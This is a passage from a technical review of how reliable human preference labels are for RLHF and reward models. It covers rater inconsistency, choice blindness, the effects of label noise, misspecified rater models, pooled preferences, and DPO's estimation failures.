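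Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found lower agreement in two widely used preference data sets, with a κ of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Raters preferred opposite responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody felt strongly.

Raters can split like this without anyone making a mistake. One prompt in HelpSteer2 reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Raters can reasonably disagree about which the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues read samples of such pairs and attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to unclear prompts or to matters such as length and complexity. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. These figures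 rest on the researchers' own readings, which agreed only moderately with one another (κ of about 0.6).

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both be right. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues count a label as an error, rather than variation, if the rater had no valid reason for it. Votes don't record raters' reasons. Some developers even ask for splits. The instructions for Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), told its 3,603 raters to rely solely on their own opinion.

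A group's average can also be stable when its members disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers and repeatedly split the labels into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. A developer can therefore measure this group's average opinion well, but can learn little from this result about how firmly any one person holds a view.

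### The same rater, asked again

Researchers rarely check self-agreement, which is how often raters give the same answer when asked again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it. They then had 16 people label 200 short texts, for example as offensive or not, and label them again two weeks later. The participants repeated their own answers 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time. The most consistent person repeated 81.5% of their answers.

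People disagreed with one another on 33.3% of answers and with their own earlier answers on 25.8%. If the two rounds were independent, about three quarters of the disagreement in this experiment (25.8/33.3) came from variation within each person, and a quarter from lasting differences between people. If some people remembered their first answers, the within-person share would look smaller than it was. The researchers deliberately chose texts that had split earlier raters, so ordinary texts should produce less of both kinds of disagreement.

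Abercrombie and colleagues hoped the two measures together would reveal why raters vary. High self-agreement with low agreement between raters would point to different viewpoints, and low values on both would point to ambiguous texts or careless work. To test this, two experts labelled each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts barely agreed with each other on some tasks, and their labels had no clear relation to the measured agreement, so the retest measured how much raters varied but couldn't explain why.

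*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the closest recent test on chatbot responses, though it is small. People compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

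With only 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and chance could account for the difference between "much" and "slightly". A change to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat the choice, so people may have reversed fewer than 32% of their choices. Still, they were judging answers to their own questions, where we would most expect them to have a preference.

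A self-agreement rate of 68% is compatible with a real preference. If someone favours one response 80% of the time and chooses independently on each occasion, the two choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is exactly 68%. The Bradley-Terry model describes such a person well, but it fits less well when a rater's judgments shift in one direction over time. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports a weighted κ of 0.54 between one person's scores for the same set of images six months apart, and attributes the change mostly to the rater becoming more alert to errors in how the images represented people. If other raters drift in the same way, a response will score lower because somebody labelled it later.

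### Opinions that form during the question

Survey researchers and psychologists found the same problem decades earlier. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers matched so poorly that many people seemed to be answering at random. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option can greatly change survey results.

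If some labels are non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real opinion, raters who see the same comparison again should agree with their earlier answer at close to chance rates. Many should also press a "no preference" button if they have one. Random answers shrink the learned reward gap between two responses. A smaller gap is sensible if nobody cares which response wins, but not if raters without an opinion fall back on a default such as judging by length.

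In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose a gamble with a likely but modest prize over one with an unlikely but large prize, then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. If raters behave the same way, direct comparisons and separate scores will sometimes rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

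In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same outcomes were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. This suggests that the wording of a labelling question can bias most raters in the same direction.

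Slovic brought such findings together in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argued that people often have no existing ranking to consult, so they build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations stand out. A constructed preference still reflects something the person cares about, so it isn't random, and the person could give the same answer if asked the identical question again. A better test is whether the answer stays the same when the wording, the format or the other options shown change.

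None of these checks can detect raters who consistently interpret the same question differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Both raters could have perfect self-agreement, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values even though it comes partly from how they understand the word.

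### Does the format change the answer?

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports an early test of reversals on chatbot responses. People scored individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of the same responses. In 58% of 500 pairs, the scores and the direct comparison did not match.

That figure overstates true reversals, because it includes every case in which one method produced a tie and the other did not. Some of the inconsistency may also be ordinary disagreement between people. But GPT-3.5, a single AI judge, was inconsistent on 59.4% of its pairs, so differences between people cannot explain all of it. Bansal and colleagues noticed that people sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more information but picked the more accurate one when they saw both together.

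The format also affected which training method looked better. One system picked its answers using a reward model trained on comparisons, and another used a reward model trained on scores. When people judged by comparison, the first system beat the untrained model by 11.2 percentage points and the second by 5.3. When people judged by scores, the first beat it by 4 points and the second by 5.

Later work found a smaller effect of format on agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five people judged images. All five gave the same verdict on 42.4% of pairs but the same score to only 5.7% of images. Most of that difference is because a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. When the researchers converted the scores into verdicts on the same 612 pairs, agreement corrected for chance (Krippendorff's α) was 0.37 for comparisons and 0.31 for scores.

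The order of options can also affect choices, even when the options are identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. There is less evidence about people comparing texts. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters stayed consistent when they saw pairs of responses again in reverse order, but they were judging how similar the responses were, not which was better. Order does affect AI judges. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave consistent verdicts on clarity and significance only 72–76% of the time when the order changed.

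### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in two public data sets with scores from 0 to 100. One, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot answers. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

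By this definition, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%. In the most striking case, one person saw the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

The PRISM rate is probably weak evidence of unstable preferences. Of 136 inconsistent pairs that the researchers examined more closely, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different responses, which was their task. The researchers selected the 43,933 pairs in the wider analysis by the similarity of their prompts, and 55% were inconsistent. In PRISM, each person sees several answers to the same prompt, so these pairs may mostly be answers that people were meant to tell apart. That would explain why the rate stayed between 54% and 55% however similar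 the researchers required the prompts to be.

A rater may have good reason to score the same exchange differently in different conversations. One person gave 100 and then 50 to the same polite reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice," but the advice may have been better the first time. PRISM raters also see competing answers on the same screen, so a score of 50 could mean that another greeting was friendlier. Even with these explanations, scores of 10, 50 and 100 don't look like careful measurements of one fixed opinion, but the rater may still have had an opinion each time.

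Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the cases to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were the same. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, mostly greetings and simple facts, and 14 to be constructed preferences. In one constructed preference, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers inferred these categories largely from the content and studied only inconsistent cases, so we can't tell from these counts how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

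The PluriHarms evidence is better, though it rests on only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differed in how harmful they were, so a gap of 15 points between them could be correct. The other three made the same request in different words:

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm scores | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
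| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across these three pairs, 16.7% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, and 70.8% stayed within 15 points. The averages for the security prompts are almost equal, so individual changes cancelled out, and a large enough group would give a steady answer. For the reactor prompts, changing the wording shifted the average by 15 points, and adding raters would not remove that shift.

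Whether the shift is a mistake depends on whether the prompts are equivalent, and a single researcher made that judgment. The two reactor prompts are about how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms" and how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. A thoughtful person might find the first somewhat more alarming, but one person gave one of them 100 and the other 0, which is harder to defend.

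### Does filtering remove careless raters or permissive ones?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Both figures overstate the change a developer would see.

The 13 points are the difference between raters with below-median inconsistency, whose harm scores averaged 13.19 points higher, and the rest. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. The 18.6% comes from simulations that drew five raters at a time. Using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Some verdicts would also flip if a developer dropped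 half the raters at random, especially since PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, but the paper gives no figure for that.

The filter also used a different definition of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped each rater's prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much the rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across themes.

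This ratio can penalise careful judgement. Suppose five prompts on one theme run from harmless to dangerous. A rater who scores all five at 95 has no variation and looks perfectly consistent. Another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which tracks the danger exactly. If the second rater spreads scores the same way on every theme, the ratio is near 1, the same as for someone clicking at random.

The results fit this concern. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, so the filter mainly keeps people who see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this to mean that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. It could equally mean that strict raters judge every prompt in a theme harmful, while permissive raters distinguish between them. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice.

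Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted a rater's inconsistency, so the filter doesn't single out an obvious social group. But it could still remove a viewpoint, because such traits also say little about a rater's views on harm. In the original analysis by Li and colleagues, raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, and raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones, but all the traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

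### Raters who defend the response they rejected

Wu tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty participants each read 20 pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one. After half the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. Four of these pages instead showed the response the person had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants couldn't go back to compare.

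The 50 people failed to point out the swap in 91% of the 200 trials (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of them missed all four of their swaps. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which connected the name with the planet Venus. After the swap, the same person praised the other response, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

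Wu's experiment measures whether people recognise an earlier choice, not whether that choice was wrong or whether they would make it again. A person could choose carefully and still miss the swap, because they forgot the details of an unfamiliar text and trusted the heading on the next page. A labelling platform records the answer when the rater clicks, before any swap could happen. Some of the reasons participants gave matched the response they had originally chosen. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

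The result undermines written explanations as a check on labels, because people can write a sensible defence of a response they rejected a moment earlier. Wu found no difference in length or timing between these defences and genuine ones.

A less prominent figure in the same paper says more about the labels themselves. The participants' choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data only 56.1% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its raters 63% of the time. Low agreement still doesn't reveal who was right, but it does suggest that a single label on one of these pairs is weak evidence of what the next person would choose. (Wu's other experiments include one that deliberately corrupts such labels before training a reward model.)

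### Tired and distressed raters

A rater's mental state could also affect their preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people who label under sustained stress may come to favour responses that offer quick and intense emotional validation. The stress might come from the conversations they compare or from their other work, such as reviewing violent or abusive material.

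Mood changes that are independent across raters would act as random error, but stress that many raters share would bias the votes in one direction. Suppose rested raters split evenly between a warm response and a plain one, stressed raters choose the warm one 60% of the time, and stressed raters supply 40% of the labels. The warm response then gets 54% of the votes and a reward advantage of 0.16, and collecting more labels would not remove that advantage.

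This hypothesis remains untested. The paper contains a plan for an audit but no data from raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain is about content moderators and safety labellers, with much less about people who compare chatbot responses. Public preference data rarely record how long a rater had been working, what they had just read or when they last took a break, so outside researchers can't yet check whether tired raters choose differently.

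## How large are the errors in learned values when the rater model is wrong?

Random error is the mildest case. If 90% of raters would choose A but 20% of the labels flip at random, through misclicks for example, A gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded votes. The inferred reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The policy's behaviour barely changes, because A still gets the higher reward and, with a penalty strength β of 0.1, the smaller gap still multiplies the policy's odds of giving A by about 35,000.

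Large gaps lose a bigger fraction of their size than small ones:

| Raters who prefer A | True gap | Votes for A after 20% flips | Inferred gap | Fraction of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 | 29% |

Adjusting β can't undo this, just as it couldn't make up for a rationality parameter that varies between comparisons. In sparse data, even the order of the rewards can change. Suppose raters compare only three pairs, in which A is better than C by 4, B is better than D by 1.5, and D is better than C by 1.5. A is therefore better than B by 1. Flips shrink the gap of 4 to 1.32 and each gap of 1.5 to 0.80. The fitted reward then puts A 1.32 above C and B 1.61 above C, so it wrongly ranks B above A.

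Rater errors that depend on the content of the responses can reverse the majority preference on a pair. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. If 20% of votes are flipped at random, A still gets 56% of them. But if 20% of raters always choose the longer response, and B is longer, A gets only 48%. Collecting more votes doesn't remove this bias. Extra votes also add less information when raters' errors are correlated, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.1, 100 votes on a pair carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

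### Can a small error about people cause a large error in the reward?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. They study learning from demonstrations, in which a program searches for the reward that makes a person's observed actions most likely under an assumed model of human behavior, usually Boltzmann rationality. They measure error in the model as the KL divergence between the person's actual behavior and the behavior the model predicts, and error in the reward as the squared distance between its inferred and true parameters.

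The pessimistic result covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set. For any limit on the KL divergence from the assumed model, however small, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data. Yet the squared error in that person's inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible, so it is unbounded if the parameters are.

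In their illustration, with some numbers added, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward has one parameter, θ, and favours large numbers when θ is near 1 and small numbers when θ is near 0. The person picks 0.9, so the Boltzmann model infers a θ near 1. But when θ is below 0.001, this person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a window $10^{-12}$ wide around 0.9. A model that included this habit would infer a θ near 0. The person still picks a number in that window less than once in 1,000 tries, so nearly all their behaviour matches the Boltzmann model.

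Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because the bias has to target the exact actions in the data. A similar case is also hard to construct from votes on pairs, because a rater has only two options. A small KL divergence therefore allows only a small change in the vote share, which greatly changes the gap in learned value between the options only when the vote is nearly unanimous. Raters who write example answers are closer to the theorem's setting, because they choose from a huge number of possible texts.

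The optimistic result is a bound on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\times(\text{average KL divergence between person and model}).$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true parameters. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the logarithm of a choice's probability curves as the parameters change, and it must be positive for both the model and the person. Hong and colleagues call this condition strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that an option can't become less attractive and then more attractive as a reward parameter keeps rising. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't make them switch to vanilla.

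For one pair under the Bradley-Terry model, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted share of the vote. It is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so $2/c$ rises from 8 to 22 to about 200. The bound is informative for moderate votes and almost useless for lopsided ones. In the example of random flips, the KL divergence between the 74% vote and the predicted 90% is 0.10, so the bound on the squared error is 2.3, while the actual squared error is $(2.20-1.05)^2$, or 1.3.

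The condition on the person, strong log-concavity, is less plausible for raters. It requires the probability of a vote for B to keep falling as B gets worse. Even random flips violate it, because the probability of a recorded vote for B never falls below 20%, though the bound still holds in this example. A rater who distrusts answers that look too good to be true would violate the condition more seriously.

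Hong and colleagues also tested how errors in the model of the player affect the inferred reward in gridworlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft. The simulated players had biases such as short-sightedness or false beliefs about how their controls worked. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward, which grew gradually as the model got worse. The researchers then recorded 10 people playing the landing game, who misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to how these people really played. But the only unknown in the game was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and a reward model has to learn far more than that.

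A linear bound can also be too loose to help. One of their corollaries covers people who discount future rewards more steeply than the model assumes. If the model assumes that each step multiplies a reward by 0.9 and the person uses 0.8, then with two actions and rewards of at most 1, the corollary's bound on the KL divergence is 20, which rules out almost nothing.

### Which mistakes does the Boltzmann model tolerate?

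In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which departures from the model do no harm. They assume unlimited demonstrations and a finite number of situations and actions. They consider two standards for the learned reward. The weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

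| How the person differs from the assumed Boltzmann model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| A different rationality parameter b, the same in every situation | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Any other pattern of errors, if the best action is always the most likely | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The best action is sometimes not the most likely | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
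| A different discount rate, or different beliefs about what actions lead to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A program that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error, so the Boltzmann model is a clear improvement. But Skalse and Abate require an exact match, and they expect a slightly wrong discount rate to give policies close to the right ones.

The reassuring result in the second row doesn't carry over to votes on pairs of texts, even though most people can probably recognise the better response in many pairs. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, people choose among all the actions at once, and some set of rewards always fits those choices exactly. There may be no set of rewards that fits votes on pairs, which is why *Attention Limited Reward Learning* could give an example where the majority chooses correctly on three pairs but the ranking is wrong.

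The stricter standard matters whenever a policy can't control the outcome. In the earlier example of a bold diagnosis and a safe list of checks, loss aversion left the individual outcomes in the right order but still made the policy too cautious.

### Simulated people with known biases

Researchers rarely know what a real person values, so they can't measure the error in an inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people, giving each one a known reward and one bias, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control over luck. A program then computed the exact probability of each candidate reward given the person's behaviour, so any failure came from the program's model of the person or from ambiguous behaviour.

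When the program wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In one grid, a person could reach a small prize nearby or a larger one further away, but planned only far enough ahead to notice the small one and walked to it. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the distant prize were not much better, so the program assigned high probability to a false reward. Similarly, if a rater judges a long answer by its first paragraph, the reward model could learn that the rest hardly matters.

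Chan and colleagues' other main finding is that biased people can reveal more about their values than perfectly rational people do, if the program knows the bias. They simulated drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four possible rewards that gave different weights to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way. Among drivers who planned three or five steps ahead, only those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

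| How far ahead the driver plans | Probability the program gave the true reward (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25%, the same as guessing |

Votes on pairs work the same way, since only raters' mistakes reveal the size of a gap.

In a set of small random environments, every bias except one made people more informative than rational people at some strength. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, with diminishing sensitivity and extra weight on losses. So even a developer who modelled raters' loss aversion perfectly might learn no more from them than from rational raters, though avoiding a wrong model would still help.

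The program also didn't need an exact model of the bias. Assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. It even helped to assume the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon for someone who had a steep discount rate. These results are encouraging, but Chan and colleagues specified the type of bias for the program, and nobody can do that with confidence for a new group of raters.

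### Options the person never considered

A rater model also has to specify which options a person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

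Freedman and colleagues simulated this with routes through grids that contained lava. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points, and the program had to infer the value of lava and of each extra step. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a program that knew the person's real options:

| Did the person consider the best option? | Options the program assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
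| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

Each row averages 24 runs. The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong options usually made no difference, but the worst run in the last row lost 24.7 points. In that run and others like it, the person chose the better of two bad routes, and the program compared the choice only with even better routes. Compared with those, the chosen route was the longest and had the most lava, so the program inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava.

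The effects in the first two rows cancel because the researchers drew the real and assumed options in the same way, so swapping the two turns every harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Developers can't count on this cancellation, because their mistakes may all go in one direction. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options when in doubt, because that makes the worst case less likely.

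In another test, one realistic bias alone caused a regret of 0.67. If people think "goal" means "end", they will only demonstrate routes that finish at the goal, even when the best route avoids the lava and never reaches the goal.

Comparisons largely avoid the problem of not knowing which options a rater considered, because the developer shows the rater both responses. The problem remains when raters write or edit answers. A rater who corrects one sentence may not have thought of restructuring the whole answer. If the rater model includes restructuring as an option they considered, the unchanged structure will be counted as evidence that they liked it.

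### Two groups fitted as one

Learned values can also be wrong when a loss fits one reward to people who want different things. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) give the example of two people, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. Each compares pairs of coffees at random temperatures, and nobody records who made each choice. The model fitted to the pooled choices mostly produces lukewarm coffee, which neither person wants.

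For example, suppose one person values iced coffee at 0, lukewarm at −1 and hot at −4, and another values hot at 0, lukewarm at −1 and iced at −4. Lukewarm then gets 61% of the pooled votes against iced and 61% against hot, while iced and hot split evenly. These votes fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with lukewarm 0.45 above the others. If β is 0.1 and the policy starts out serving all three equally often, it ends up serving lukewarm 98% of the time.

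If everyone has to drink the same coffee, lukewarm may be a fair compromise, because its average value to the two people is −1, against −2 for either extreme. It is a poor result if the policy could have asked each person which they preferred. Lukewarm would lose to both extremes if each person disliked it almost as much as the opposite extreme.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in a small language model. They simulated one rater who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens and another who liked sentences of 30 to 50. After training on 32,768 pooled choices, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater's own model did. They then simulated a single rater who liked both short and long sentences, and the model correctly learned to write both, so the earlier failure came from treating two raters as one. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without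 knowing who had made each choice, but the same method failed with the language model.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a score learned from pooled votes depends partly on the choice of pairs and loss, so it is not a neutral measure of human preference, and that DPO has the same problem.

### Flipping labels in real preference data

Wu, whose experiment on unnoticed swaps came up earlier, also measured how much label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu trained two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), on the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, after flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels at random.

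Flipping 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses on test data. The DeBERTa figure is close to what simple arithmetic predicts, since flipping 16.3% of labels would halve the gap on a pair where about 94% of raters truly prefer the same response. But at 32.6% flips, every gap in a perfectly fitted model would shrink by at least 65%, so Gemma's scores can't have been accurate log-odds throughout.

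Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward, hardly changed at first:

| Labels flipped (DeBERTa) | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs on which the model reversed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

At 10% corruption, a developer who checked only accuracy would probably notice nothing, even though the model's choice had changed on one test pair in nine. The choices that became wrong were mostly offset by others that became right. Wu could detect the corruption statistically, but only by training several models or comparing against one trained on clean labels, which developers don't usually have.

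These flips were in addition to any errors already in the data. Large errors of this kind occur in practice. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

Flipping half the labels leaves no information in them, but the model's scores still tended to rise with response length (rank correlation 0.39). A reward model can therefore favour long answers even if its labels don't.

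Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the largest reward gaps left most of the signal intact and reversed DeBERTa's ranking of 23% of test pairs. Flipping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal and reversed the ranking of 40%. Wu attributes this to reward models learning disproportionately from close pairs.

This is worrying because people are most likely to be inconsistent on close pairs. But an inconsistent rater would get about half of those labels wrong, while Wu reversed all of them. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if raters shared a bias on close pairs. Inconsistent raters should do less damage.

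Finally, Wu tested whether worse reward models choose worse responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Wu then scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. When that model also made the selection, choosing from 64 responses instead of taking one at random raised the score by 0.335. This gain shrank as the share of flipped labels increased, and disappeared at 50%. But every reward model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of responses grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

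The final judge was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, so it would share any biases in those labels. The test therefore measures the harm from random label flips but can't detect a bias that the original raters shared.

### A shared bias in a trained language model

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) give the most direct recent measurement of such a bias. They signed each response in pairs from UltraFeedback with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, then simulated 60 raters who voted by the Bradley-Terry rule plus a bonus for certain kinds of name. The bonus averaged about 1.0 in log-odds for gender and for race, so if two responses were equally good, a typical rater would choose the one with the favoured kind of name 73% of the time.

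DPO training raised a model's probability of signing with the favoured kind of name from 0.5 to 0.96. Random flips would have left it near 0.5, since they favour neither kind. When the researchers gave the bonus its own term in the loss, 81% to 95% of the shift disappeared, which confirms that most of it came from the mistaken rater model. They got similar results with models of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

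They also trained on MultiPref, which has 30,847 votes from 227 real raters after ties are removed. DPO made the model's answers longer, and a separate term for length removed about half of the increase. We can't tell from votes alone whether raters share a bias toward longer answers or really prefer them, so the half that was removed may not have been a mistake.

Reward models can pass on their biases in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) used three ordinary reward models to label data for DPO. Training a Gemma 2 model on those labels made its answers 16% to 26% longer on average and increased their use of bold text. Because the labels came from reward models, the experiment measures how a reward model's bias affects later training, but not how much of that bias came from raters.

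### When the raters follow the model and DPO still fails

Some failures that look like rater error come from limits on what the policy can represent. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO can reverse a preference even with unlimited votes from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can give every response any probability. A real language model can't do this because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs. Changing the probability of one response therefore also changes others.

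Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Any change in θ that makes A more likely makes B less likely. The policy starts at θ = 0, with all three equally likely.

Suppose nearly all the votes compare A with C. Raters correctly prefer A 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by raising θ. With β = 1, it settles at θ = 1:

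| Policy | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| After two-stage RLHF with the correct reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than before training. Two-stage RLHF does much better with the same limited policy, because a separate reward model can learn all three rewards before the policy's limits force a trade-off. This advantage depends on an accurate reward model, which requires enough votes on the other pairs.

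The result depends on how often raters see each pair. In this example, DPO moves in the wrong direction if raters compare A with C more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. If they see all three pairs equally often, DPO correctly favours B. Misspecified rater models cause the same sensitivity to pair frequency, so finding it in a trained policy doesn't show whether the problem is with the raters or the policy.

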